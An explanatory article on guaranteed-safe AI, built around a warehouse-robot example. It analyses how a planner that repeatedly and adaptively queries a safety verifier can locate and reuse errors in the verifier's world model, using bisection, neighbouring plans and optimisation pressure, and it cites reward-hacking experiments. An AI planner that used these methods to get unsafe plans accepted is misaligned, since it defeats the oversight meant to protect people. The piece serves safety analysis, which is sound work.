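# How repeated queries to a verifier expose errors in its world model

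## What is being checked when a verifier accepts a plan?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system may act only after a separate procedure has shown mathematically that the action meets a written safety standard. The name and usual definition come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They object that ordinary testing finds examples of bad behaviour without putting a limit on how much remains. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues instead want a numerical guarantee, which they propose to get from three components.

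The *world model* is a mathematical description of how actions affect the world. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that accepts a plan if, according to the world model, the plan meets the safety specification. The *planner* is the AI system that proposes plans, and it may use the verifier's earlier answers to choose later plans. The proposal leaves open how the planner works, and it may be a neural network that nobody can interpret. A plan can be a robot's route, a piece of code or a DNA sequence for a laboratory to synthesise. It has no effect on the world until the verifier accepts it.

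### One plan, from proposal to verdict

For example, a robot might carry crates around a warehouse. Its world model contains a map of the floor, the positions of the racks, the ways people may walk, and a rule for the robot's braking distance, d. If the robot brakes as hard as the floor's grip allows, d = v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number for how well the wheels grip. The engineers measured μ as 0.6 when they built the model. The safety specification requires the robot to stop before the painted line of a pedestrian crossing whenever someone is on the crossing.

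The planner submits a *query*, which is one plan for the verifier to check. In this plan, the robot drives down aisle seven at 2 metres per second and starts braking half a metre before the line. The verifier calculates a stopping distance of 4/(2 × 0.6 × 9.81), or about 0.34 metres, and finds that the robot would stop 16 centimetres short of the line. It checks the rest of the route in the same way. Every step passes, so the verifier's answer, or *verdict*, is "accept", and the robot sets off.

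Now suppose contractors have resurfaced the end of aisle seven with a smoother coating, on which μ is only 0.3. The robot needs 0.68 metres to stop and ends up 18 centimetres past the line. The verifier's arithmetic was correct, but its value for μ was out of date. This is a *false acceptance*, in which the verifier accepts a plan that would violate the specification. A *false rejection* is the opposite mistake. If the map still shows a rack that staff have removed, the verifier will reject a safe route through the empty space. The false rejection wastes time, whereas the false acceptance puts a moving robot on a crossing with a person on it.

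### A proof about the model

The proof was correct but did not catch the wrong friction value, because it was a proof about the model. This is a long-known limit of formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove properties of systems. *Quest for correctness*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, says that this kind of verification is "only as good as the model of the system". A better verifier does not remove this limit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and even near the top, where the verifier can prove that the probability of failure is zero, they add the words "relative to the world model". For the same reason, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the working system among the factors that determine how good evidence from formal verification is.

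Critics of the approach start from this gap. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that the three-part design only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail through its own bugs. They had no proof that covered the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer that ran the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software. The comparison is a little unfair to guaranteed safe AI, which proposes to model the physical part as well, though a wrong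 friction value would be an error in that physical model.

The defenders answer that a model can be true without being exact. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that safety requires a model to be sound (everything it implies is true) but not complete (everything true follows from it). For example, a model can put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. In the warehouse, the engineers could replace "μ is 0.6" with "μ is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8". The verifier would then have to allow for a stopping distance of 1.02 metres, and it would reject the route down aisle seven. It would also falsely reject many routes that are safe on a dry, rough floor. The range could also be wrong. Spilled oil with a μ of 0.1 would give a stopping distance of about 2 metres, which is more than the verifier would have allowed for. Conservative modelling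 makes false acceptances rarer, but it rules them out only if every bound in the model is right.

Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, adds a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions while the system runs and switches to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. This helps with errors that can be detected early, but on the smooth coating the first sign of trouble is that the robot is already sliding.

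Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the model's unreliability in the guarantee. In their very simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, a plan of n steps that passes the proof should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in 1,000 per step and 100 steps, that is about 90%. The calculation requires the error probability to hold for the steps of the particular plan being checked, so it would fail for a plan chosen because its steps fall where the model is wrong.

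World models of the kind the proposal needs are at an early stage. The largest funded effort is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), describes the modelling languages and tools as still under construction, with cybersecurity as the first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one team has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, but the agency has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Models that learn from observation are much further along, but *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) notes that their builders design them for prediction and often leave out the assumptions and limits on which a safety claim depends.

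### The base error rate

How often does a verifier accept a plan it should have refused? The question has no answer until somebody says which plans. Let D be a probability distribution over plans, such as the routes that a simple route-finder would produce for a typical month of orders. The *base error rate*, written ε from here on, is the probability that the verifier falsely accepts a plan chosen without knowledge of the model's errors:

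ε = Pr(the verifier accepts P, and P would violate the specification), with P drawn from D.

The ε here counts wrong verdicts on whole plans, whereas the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation counts wrong time steps.

This rate is easily confused with two others. Suppose an operator draws 100,000 routes from D, of which 5,000 are unsafe. The verifier accepts 80,000 routes, and 100 of those are unsafe. Then ε is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The share of accepted routes that are unsafe is 100 in 80,000, or 0.125%. The share of unsafe routes that the verifier accepts is 100 in 5,000, or 2%, which is twenty times ε. A verifier can therefore have a very low base error rate mainly because unsafe plans are rare in D, even if it is mediocre at catching them.

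To estimate ε, the operator needs routes whose real outcomes are known. If the developers have already used those routes to tune the model, the estimate will make the model look more accurate than it is, so developers usually keep some routes out of development and use them for testing. Data set aside in this way are called a *holdout set*.

The estimate then holds only for D. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same operating conditions, and even that may stop being true if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. In the warehouse, suppose that one route in 1,000 brakes late on the resurfaced strip and that these are the only false acceptances, so the base error rate is 0.1%. If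 half the routes in a new set brake late on that strip, the same verifier will be wrong about half of them, even though its world model hasn't changed. A planner that chooses routes based on what the verifier has accepted is no longer drawing from D, so the measured ε does not apply to its plans.

### Two meanings of "random"

An engineer who calls a verifier's errors random may mean that chance affects every check, or that the errors got into the model by accident in the past. The two cases are very different for a planner that can query the verifier repeatedly.

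*Fresh noise* is error drawn anew at each check, so the same plan may get different verdicts. Verifiers that work by sampling have it. Suppose the specification allows the robot to overrun the crossing in at most one trip in 10,000, and a certain route would overrun it once in 1,000 trips. The verifier simulates 1,000 trips with randomly moving pedestrians and accepts the route if none ends in an overrun. This unsafe route passes with probability 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Repeating the check reduces the risk of accepting it. If the operator requires the route to pass ten separate checks, its chance of acceptance falls to about one in 22,000.

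A *frozen error* arose by accident but is now a fixed property of the model, so it recurs whenever the verifier checks the same plan. Chance contributed to the error in the friction value when the engineers took their measurement and when the contractors arrived, but it has had no effect since. Ten checks of the aisle-seven route will therefore give ten false acceptances. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the standard engineering argument for redundancy, in which two components that each fail at most once in n cases fail together at most once in n² cases, provided that their failures are independent. Running one verifier twice gives no such gain against a frozen error, and neither does running two different verifiers that share the world model containing it.

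A small change in the software can turn noise that varies between checks into an error that stays the same. Programmers often fix the "seed" from which a computer generates its random numbers, so that results are reproducible. With a fixed seed, the sampling verifier simulates the same 1,000 sets of pedestrians at every check, so a route that passes once by luck will pass every time.

Learned world models also have errors that stay the same from query to query, but these are less obvious. In *Physically Viable World Models* (2026), Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues built simulated scenes that look nearly the same but differ in their physics. For example, when a robot arm pushes a free-standing wall along the same path, the wall slides or topples depending on the friction of the floor and the height of contact. In another scene, the arm pours a liquid that may be as thin as water or as thick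 as honey. The models they tested had learned to predict from images and video, and often gave plausible answers that ignored the property that decides the outcome. The researchers warn that such a model can certify behaviour that would be unsafe in reality. More footage does not necessarily help, because the same footage fits several different physical systems.

Some frozen errors are more useful to a planner than others. Suppose the world model saves time by storing past simulation results in a table under short numerical fingerprints, and one dangerous route happens to have the same fingerprint as a harmless one. The verifier will accept the dangerous route every time. A planner that finds this route can submit it again, but it can't use the route to find others, because similar routes have unrelated fingerprints. By contrast, any route that brakes late on the smooth strip in aisle seven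 exploits the error there, whatever the robot is carrying and wherever it goes next, so a planner can learn to brake late there. This is a *triggerable error*, meaning a frozen error tied to a feature of plans that the planner can learn to produce. How triggerable an error is depends on the planner as well as the error, because a more capable planner can pick out subtler features.

### What the planner gets to see

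How quickly a planner can learn such a feature depends on what the verifier returns for each query. At minimum, the verifier returns a verdict of accept or reject, and the planner can combine these verdicts to estimate the feature. Suppose the planner resubmits the aisle-seven route with braking points 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 metres before the line, and the verdicts are accept, accept and reject. The model's stopping distance must then lie between 0.3 and 0.4 metres, so the planner can try 0.35 next. A query chosen using earlier verdicts is an *adaptive query*, and the sequence of verdicts the planner has received so far is its *transcript*.

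A score reveals more than an accept-or-reject answer. If the verifier reports its safety margin, which is 16 centimetres for the original route, the planner can calculate the stopping distance of 0.34 metres from one query and then use the formula to find a μ of 0.6. An upper bound on the probability of harm is also a score, and the planner can compare the scores of two slightly different plans to see which change helped.

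Many verifiers return a counterexample when they reject a plan. This is a specific course of events that the model allows and in which the plan breaks the specification. According to Katoen's *Introduction to Model Checking*, people normally replay the counterexample in simulation, revise the model, the design or the property they were checking, and run the checker again. ARIA's programme intends this loop to run between machines. Ammann wants the software to store counterexamples and feed them into the next round of the agents' search, with checking fast enough to keep pace with the agents. These agents are looking for proofs and certificates, and rich feedback clearly helps with that. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with David Dalrymple, adds that feedback from a proof checker is much harder to game than feedback from a set of tests, because a proof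 has to cover all cases. That is a strong argument for software, but a proof about a warehouse floor covers only the cases in the model, which leaves out the smooth strip.

Finally, the planner may have the world model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues want outside experts and regulators to be able to audit the assumptions behind a guarantee, which is a good reason to publish the model. A planner with its own copy can privately run as many checks as its computing power allows. A *query budget*, a fixed limit on how many plans may be submitted or accepted before checking stops, would then not count most of the planner's search.

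All four kinds of feedback describe the verifier's model of the floor rather than the floor itself. The planner can learn from verdicts alone that the verifier allows late braking in aisle seven, but it needs evidence from outside the loop, such as a record of where the robot stopped, to learn that the verifier is wrong to allow it.

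## How do many queries make a rare error likely to be found?

Suppose the engineers remove the smooth coating in aisle seven but miss another patch of it in front of the crossing in aisle twelve. The friction there is also 0.3, not the 0.6 used in the model, so at 2 metres per second the robot needs 0.68 metres to stop instead of 0.34. The verifier therefore falsely accepts any route on which the robot reaches the patch at that speed and starts braking between 0.34 and 0.68 metres before the line. Such routes are rare in the distribution D, because the ordinary route-finder seldom sends the robot down aisle twelve and nearly always has it brake a metre or more before a crossing. Assume that one route in a million from D is falsely accepted, so ε = 0.000001, and that the model has no other errors.

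### Independent plans

The simplest planner ignores its verdicts and draws every route independently from D. One route avoids a false acceptance with probability 1 − ε, and k routes all avoid it with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. The chance of at least one false acceptance in k queries is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ,

which for small ε is very close to 1 − e^(−kε).

| Routes submitted (k) | Expected false acceptances (kε) | Chance of at least one |
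|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

A person who submitted 20 routes a day would need about 137 years to reach a million. Software that gets a verdict every hundredth of a second would need less than three hours. Testing on the human scale would probably miss the patch, since 1,000 test routes from D miss it 99.9% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same mismatch for chatbots, which developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries before the public sends them billions. Their version of the formula gives each query its own probability of causing a failure, and they find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

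The formula needs the error rate of the verifier in use, not an average over verifiers the engineers might have built. Suppose nine world models in ten would have no errors, and the tenth would falsely accept one route in 100,000. The average rate is still one in a million, but the chance of a false acceptance in a million queries is only about 10%, because nine times out of ten there are no errors to find. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a measured example. A small language model solved the average problem in a mathematics test 27% of the time, so ten attempts should have solved 96% of the problems if all were equally hard. The model's solve rates on the individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128.

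A false acceptance also does no harm until the robot drives the route. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of routes and the operator runs one accepted route, picked at random. That route is unsafe with probability 1.25 in a million, however many routes the planner submitted. Iyengar proves more generally that the reliability of a randomly chosen accepted answer levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had earlier concluded, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that no amount of computing raises this limit.

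When good plans are scarce, a plan that the verifier accepts can be very unlikely to be good. Suppose the operator wants a delivery within 40 seconds and no safe route is that fast. If the planner submits 40-second routes until the verifier accepts one, the accepted route will be unsafe.

### Checking the same plan again

Repeated checks reduce random errors only if the operator, not the planner, decides how to combine the results. Suppose each check independently accepts an unsafe route with probability 1/4. If the planner may resubmit the route and needs only one acceptance, the chance of getting it within three attempts is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%. If the operator runs three checks and takes the majority, the chance of accepting the route falls to 16%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves that when each independent check errs with probability at most 1/3, a majority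 of N checks errs with probability at most e^(−N/18).

Even a million queries add little to the cost of this defence. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) gives a number of repeats that makes every majority verdict correct at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For L queries and an error probability of at most ν per check, it is the smallest odd number that is at least

2 ln(L/δ) / (1 − 2ν)².

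With ν = 0.1, a million routes and δ = 1%, that comes to 59 checks per route. A billion routes would need 81.

None of this helps against the frozen error in aisle twelve. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026), which uses majority votes in the same way, excludes persistent errors. Other errors are neither fully random nor frozen. Iyengar gives each candidate answer its own probability q that a check will accept it, and the verdict never changes if q is 0 or 1. Repetition makes an unsafe plan with a q of 0.7 more likely to be accepted, since a majority of nine checks accepts it 90% of the time. Using different judges does not necessarily help either. A third of the wrong answers in one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

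A persistent error is also worth more to the planner because it can be reused. If the planner needs a million queries to find a falsely accepted route and the robot then drives that route 1,000 times, the search took 1,000 queries per drive, and that number falls with each further drive. If the error instead came from noise that changed with each query, the planner would have to get lucky again whenever the operator rechecked the route. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reliability matters to learning systems too. In one experiment, language models were trained on arithmetic problems with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The models learned to exploit the word when it worked every time, but not when it worked only half the time. In the latter case, their training went almost as well as with a correct checker.

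### Neighbouring plans

The error in aisle twelve is triggerable, so the planner can take one falsely accepted route and lower the speed by 1% or move the braking point by a few centimetres to look for another. Some changes will take the robot off the patch, and others will make it brake so late that the verifier rejects the route. Suppose the changed route is still falsely accepted with probability 0.3. The second false acceptance then takes 1/0.3, or about three, queries on average, instead of the million it would take if false acceptances were unrelated. The chance of ten failures in a row is below 3%. A planner that keeps varying the routes it finds this way collects 100 false acceptances in roughly 1,000,330 queries, whereas independent draws would need 100 million.

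Software testers have good evidence that errors cluster in this way. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, cite several independent studies in which a faulty program's failing inputs usually formed contiguous blocks or strips rather than scattered points. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) recommends spreading tests out for this reason. A world model made of physical formulas probably behaves much like these numerical programs, because one wrong constant affects every plan that depends on it. It is less clear how far the pattern applies to world models that are large neural networks.

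Clustering helps much less in finding the first error. A tester who expects errors to occur in blocks can avoid testing the same neighbourhood twice. But Huang and colleagues cite an analysis in which even a tester who knew the failing region's size, shape and orientation needed at least half as many tests as random testing. For the warehouse, that is at least 500,000 queries instead of a million.

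### Tracing the edge of the accepted region

A planner that uses earlier verdicts to choose its next query can do much better than this. Suppose it searches for the latest braking point the verifier accepts, since braking later saves a fraction of a second at each stop. The verifier accepts braking 1 metre before the line and rejects braking at the line itself, so the planner tries the midpoint, 0.5 metres, and then the midpoint of whichever half contains the edge, where the verdict changes. This method, called *bisection*, halves the interval with each query, so ten queries locate the edge to within a millimetre.

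A verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Twenty verdicts can distinguish about a million cases (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and bisection comes close to that limit. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares chosen queries with random examples for locating a threshold on a line with accuracy η. The number needed is proportional to log(1/η) for chosen queries and to 1/η for random examples. For an accuracy of one in a million, a learner needs about 20 chosen queries or roughly a million random examples.

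Now suppose the warehouse has 200 crossings, and the planner searches for the latest permitted braking point at each. At ten queries per crossing, this takes 2,000 queries. At aisle twelve, the first midpoint it tries, 0.5 metres, is a false acceptance. The independent-search formula doesn't apply to this search, because the planner is no longer drawing from D. Under that formula, 2,000 queries would have found a false acceptance with probability 0.2%.

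Real plans have more than one adjustable quantity, but tracing an edge still takes few queries. Huang and colleagues propose starting from one failing input and moving in a fixed direction until the program stops failing, then turning back, halving the step and continuing in this way until the search is close to the edge. Going both ways along each of d quantities gives 2d directions. With five quantities, such as speed, braking point, load, position in the aisle and angle of approach, and about ten queries in each direction, a planner could roughly outline the accepted region around one route from about 100 verdicts.

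A planner that can compose its own queries may need far fewer of them to find an error. Wang and Dughmi also consider a learner that must choose from a fixed pool of randomly drawn points. When the boundary is a straight line across a plane, this learner can need a number of queries proportional to 1/η, while one that can query any point still needs only log(1/η). An operator could therefore slow the search by letting the planner choose only among routes that a separate route-finder has drawn from D, but the operator would also lose much of the benefit of a clever planner.

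Feedback that includes more than a verdict speeds up the search further. In an experiment by Lu, a program searched for one correct repair among 2,187 possible programs. With verdicts alone, it tried candidates in a fixed order and needed 1,094 verifier calls on average. When each rejection came with an input on which the candidate failed, it could skip every other candidate that failed on the same input, and it needed about 10 calls. Both searches ended at the same program, and the feedback did not change what the verifier would accept. Similarly, bisection in the warehouse makes it possible to find existing false acceptances with far fewer queries, without creating new ones.

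### Reaching an error and recognising it

After its 2,000 queries, the planner has found that the verifier accepts braking as late as 0.34 metres before the line at all 200 crossings. This is correct at 199 of them but wrong in aisle twelve, where the safe limit is 0.68 metres, a figure that appears nowhere in the transcript. The verdicts would have been identical if the whole floor had been rough, so the planner could not detect the error from them, even with more queries.

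This also qualifies the clustering calculation. Varying a falsely accepted route is an efficient way to find more of them, but something has to lead the planner to vary that route rather than any of the thousands that the verifier accepted correctly. Software testers don't have this difficulty because they see the program fail. A planner can overcome it in three ways.

The planner may have information about the world that the verifier's model lacks. Suppose it has read the contractors' invoice, which lists a smooth coating in aisle twelve. It can then calculate the true stopping distance itself and needs only one query, braking at 0.5 metres, to confirm that the verifier would allow the overrun. The independent case required a million queries because the planner didn't know where the model was wrong.

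Alternatively, the planner may see what happens when the robot carries out accepted plans, which can reveal an error without an accident. If the robot brakes a metre before the line in aisle twelve, it stops safely, but the log records a stopping distance of 0.68 metres instead of the predicted 0.34. From that one trip, the planner can work out that the friction is half the value in the model. The operator can learn the same thing from the log and correct the model, so the danger depends partly on who acts on the discrepancy first.

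The remaining way doesn't require the planner to recognise an error. If the planner's objective is higher where the model is wrong, choosing the best-scoring plan will tend to select one that relies on an error. A planner that prefers fast routes will brake 0.34 metres before every crossing, including the one in aisle twelve, because that is the fastest behaviour the verifier accepts.

Suppose again that the planner draws a million independent routes from D, but the operator now runs the fastest accepted route instead of a random one. If falsely accepted routes are faster than all the safe ones, the robot will drive an unsafe route whenever the million include a falsely accepted one. The probability of driving an unsafe route rises from the earlier 1.25 in a million to 63%. Iyengar proves a matching result for systems that submit their top-scoring answer. As the number of candidates grows,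 their accuracy approaches the accuracy of the very highest-scoring answers, which may be better or worse than the average for accepted answers.

Statisticians call a simple form of this effect the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces an example by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the effect in 2006. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 1,000 such options, the highest would average about 3.2, even though every true value is still zero.

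In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) show a planner running into an error in a learned world model in this way. They used a standard search method to steer a simulated agent through a door in a wall. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 that the world model predicted would end closest to the goal, sampled 300 more around those, and continued for 30 rounds, or 9,000 candidates in all. The predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking, but when the researchers ran the best plan from each round in the simulator, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. When they extended the search to 60 rounds, success fell to 28%.

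Tian and colleagues traced the failures to incorrect position labels in the training data, which made the model underestimate by half how far an action moves the agent. This frozen error resembles the wrong friction value. The search procedure had no information about the labels and kept oversized actions only because they scored well. After the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the model, the success rate after 30 rounds rose to 82%. They also tried to identify failing plans without executing them, using scores calculated from the model's predictions or from the planned actions. The best of these scores reached only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planner in this experiment received a predicted distance for every candidate, which gave it more information than a planner that receives only verdicts.

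### When the search comes to nothing

Each step of this mechanism can fail. If the errors are scattered, as in the fingerprint example, finding one doesn't help find the next, and bisection doesn't help either. Wang and Dughmi show that when only one of n points gets a positive answer, a learner may need a number of queries proportional to n, because each negative answer rules out only one point.

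Limiting the number of queries protects against blind search. If plans are chosen without knowledge of the model's errors, and each has probability ε of being falsely accepted, the chance of at least one false acceptance in k queries is at most kε, even if the plans are similar. For 10,000 queries and an ε of one in a million, that is 1%. But the planner that traced the braking limit at every crossing needed only 2,000 queries, so a limit that makes random search unlikely to succeed may still leave a directed search more queries than it needs.

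Finally, training or search may not favour the errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined tests that rewarded a language model for writing correct programs but consistently accepted some wrong ones. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such training. Egashira and colleagues found that models came to use a phrase less, even though it triggered false acceptances, when it was rare at first and went with worse answers. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and in six of them a longer search lost at most 8% of the problems it had already solved. In the warehouse, a planner penalised for hard braking, perhaps to protect fragile crates, would slow down early at every crossing and might never submit a route that the patch in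 aisle twelve makes unsafe.

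## What has been proved about accidental errors under adaptive queries?

The warehouse examples show how a planner that learns from verdicts can beat the kε limit on blind search, but they don't settle what holds for every possible planner. General proofs exist for simpler systems that also make rare accidental errors and whose users can also choose each query after seeing earlier answers. These systems include Bloom filters, which check whether an item is on a list; message authentication codes, which check whether a message is genuine; and lattice-based encryption, which occasionally decrypts a message wrongly.

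### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom published in 1970, is a compact substitute for a list. Suppose a mail server has a list of approved senders and treats everyone else's mail as spam. The server stores a row of 16 bits, all initially 0, instead of the full list. It uses two hash functions, rules that turn any text into a number with no visible pattern, to give each address two positions in the row. To add an address, the server sets the bits at both positions to 1. Anna's positions are 3 and 11, Ben's are 7 and 14, and Carla's are 3 and 9, so five bits are now 1.

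When mail arrives, the server accepts it if both of the sender's bits are 1. It always accepts Anna. It rejects Eve, whose positions are 2 and 11, because bit 2 is still 0. Dave isn't on the list, but the server accepts him because his positions are 7 and 9, which Ben's and Carla's addresses have already set to 1. This is a *false positive*, the filter's version of a false acceptance. The chance that the server accepts a stranger's address is (5/16)², or about 10%. Larger filters make fewer mistakes. To hold n items with a false positive rate of ε, a filter needs at least about n log₂(1/ε) bits, however long the items are. For a million addresses and a rate of one in 1,000, that is about 10 million bits.

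Dave's acceptance is a frozen error: it depended on chance when the server picked its hash functions, but the filter will now accept him every time. The usual guarantee is that an unlisted address fixed in advance has at most an ε probability of being a false positive, taken over the choice of hash functions. It doesn't cover an address chosen after seeing how the filter treated others. A spammer could choose addresses this way by sending mail to their own account on the server and watching what gets through.

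Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, use a game to define a stronger guarantee. An adversary chooses a list of n items, and the owner builds a filter for it with fresh random choices. The adversary makes t queries, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. It then names an item that is neither on the list nor among its queries, and wins if the filter accepts that item. The filter is *(n, t, ε)-resilient* if no adversary can win with probability above ε.

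With resilience, a spammer can still reuse an address that has already worked, but earlier answers don't help in finding another. Each new query has a chance of at most ε of being a false positive, so an adaptive adversary's chance of finding at least one in k new queries is at most kε (for k up to t), the same limit as for blind search.

Ordinary filters don't have this property. If the hash functions are public, the spammer can find false positives without querying the filter. If they are secret, the spammer can still learn the filter's behaviour from its answers. A filter with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states. Suppose the spammer queries random addresses and discards every state that would have given a different answer. A state that differs from the real filter on a fraction δ of addresses remains after t queries with probability (1 − δ)ᵗ, so after a number of queries proportional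 to m/δ, any remaining state is probably a good copy of the filter. Because false positives are rare, the copy must be accurate enough to predict most of them, which takes a number of queries proportional to m/ε₀, where ε₀ = 2^(−m/n) is roughly the lowest error rate that m bits allow.

For the million-address filter, m/ε₀ is about 10 billion. Blind guessing would find a false positive about every 1,000 queries, so the learning attack is a poor way to find the first few. But after the attack, the spammer can produce any number of false positives without sending another query.

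The difficult step is finding a state that fits all the answers, because there are 2^10,000,000 possible states, too many to search. It is easy to calculate a filter's answers from its list and random choices, but the spammer has to do the reverse. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Naor and Yogev prove that if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient adversary could defeat every filter that uses substantially less memory than the list. This also holds for filters that give partly random answers or change their memory after each query, so random answers alone can't replace cryptography. Against these filters, the adversary may need a number of queries proportional to m/ε₀².

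If one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography assumes, the owner can protect the filter by picking a secret key and using it to scramble every item before adding it or looking it up. The scrambling is a pseudorandom permutation, meaning that it gives different items different results and that nobody without the key can feasibly tell it from a random rearrangement of all possible items. If it were truly random, a new address would land on a random unused point however the spammer chose it, so it would be a false positive with probability at most ε. A spammer who did noticeably better against the real scrambling could use that success to tell it from a random one. The key adds perhaps 128 bits to the filter's 10 million, and the owner could publish everything except the key. Naor and Yogev also wrote a version that runs about as fast as unprotected filters.

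An adversary with unlimited computing power could work out the key from the answers. For this case, Naor and Yogev construct a filter that withstands t queries with memory proportional to n log₂(1/ε) + t. The filter holds more randomness than t answers can reveal. Each query requires only a constant number of additional bits because a lookup can compare hashes one bit at a time and stop at the first mismatch, usually within a bit or two. Even so, the memory has to grow with the number of queries. If the million addresses average 25 characters, the exact list takes about 200 million bits and has no false positives, so a filter that withstands billions of queries would probably be larger than the list it replaces.

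### Repairing a filter after an error

The game above doesn't allow the adversary to name an item it has already queried, but repeated queries can also do damage. Suppose a database keeps its records on a slow disk and a filter in fast memory, and searches the disk only when the filter returns yes. A user who finds one false positive can request that item a million times, and each request causes a useless disk search.

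In *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* (2017), Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues designed the broom filter, which corrects each false positive once the database has discovered it. For each listed item, the filter keeps a fingerprint made up of the first bits of the item's hash. It answers yes if the queried item's hash begins with any of these fingerprints. With a million items and an ε of one in 1,000, a fingerprint has about 30 bits. An unlisted item has about a one in a billion chance of matching a given fingerprint, and so about a one in 1,000 chance of matching any of the million.

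When a disk search shows that the queried item isn't there, the broom filter finds the listed item whose fingerprint matched and lengthens that fingerprint, bit by bit, until it no longer matches the query. Each added bit has an even chance of ending the match, so two bits are enough on average. Bender and colleagues prove that the filter has a *sustained* false-positive rate of ε, meaning that every query for an unlisted item gets a wrong yes with probability at most ε, whatever the earlier answers were and even if the user has asked for the same item before. A million such queries would cause at most about 1,000 useless searches, instead of nearly a million.

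The extra bits must come from the full hash of the listed item, which the small filter doesn't contain, so each repair needs access to the true list on the disk. This adds little work, because the database has just gone to the disk anyway. Bender and colleagues also prove that the access is necessary. If a filter is told only that its answer was wrong and has to repair itself from its own memory, the number of bits it needs is at least proportional to the smaller of n log n and n log log u, where u is the number of possible items. Its memory per item would then grow with n and u, whereas an ordinary filter's depends only on ε.

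The database can also undo a repair by deleting an item and later adding it again with its original short fingerprint. The old false positive then returns, and a user who can trigger deletions could exploit this repeatedly. The broom filter therefore keeps the extra bits of deleted items until it changes its hash function.

### Message authentication

A message authentication code lets people who share a secret key detect forged messages. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver accepts the message if the tag is valid. A forger without the key can only guess. According to the textbook chapter *Message Authentication Codes*, q guesses at a secret string of λ bits succeed with probability at most q/2^λ. If the string has 64 bits, a million guesses have at most about a one in 18 trillion chance of success.

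A real forger can do more than guess, since it may have seen genuine tags and can watch which of its attempts the receiver accepts. Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin pointed out in 2004 that these attempts, called verification queries, can help the forger much more than their number suggests. Dodis, Kiltz and colleagues explain in *Message Authentication, Revisited* (2012) that this depends on whether a message can have more than one valid tag.

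In a deterministic scheme, each message has exactly one valid tag, so the forger can predict the receiver's answers until its first success. If it has seen a message's valid tag, it knows that only that tag will pass. For any other message, the answer will be "reject". The forger could therefore have chosen the same attempts without seeing the answers. If it picks one of the q attempts at random and makes only that one, it keeps at least 1/q of its chance of success. So if no forger can succeed in a single attempt with probability above p, none can succeed in q attempts with probability above qp.

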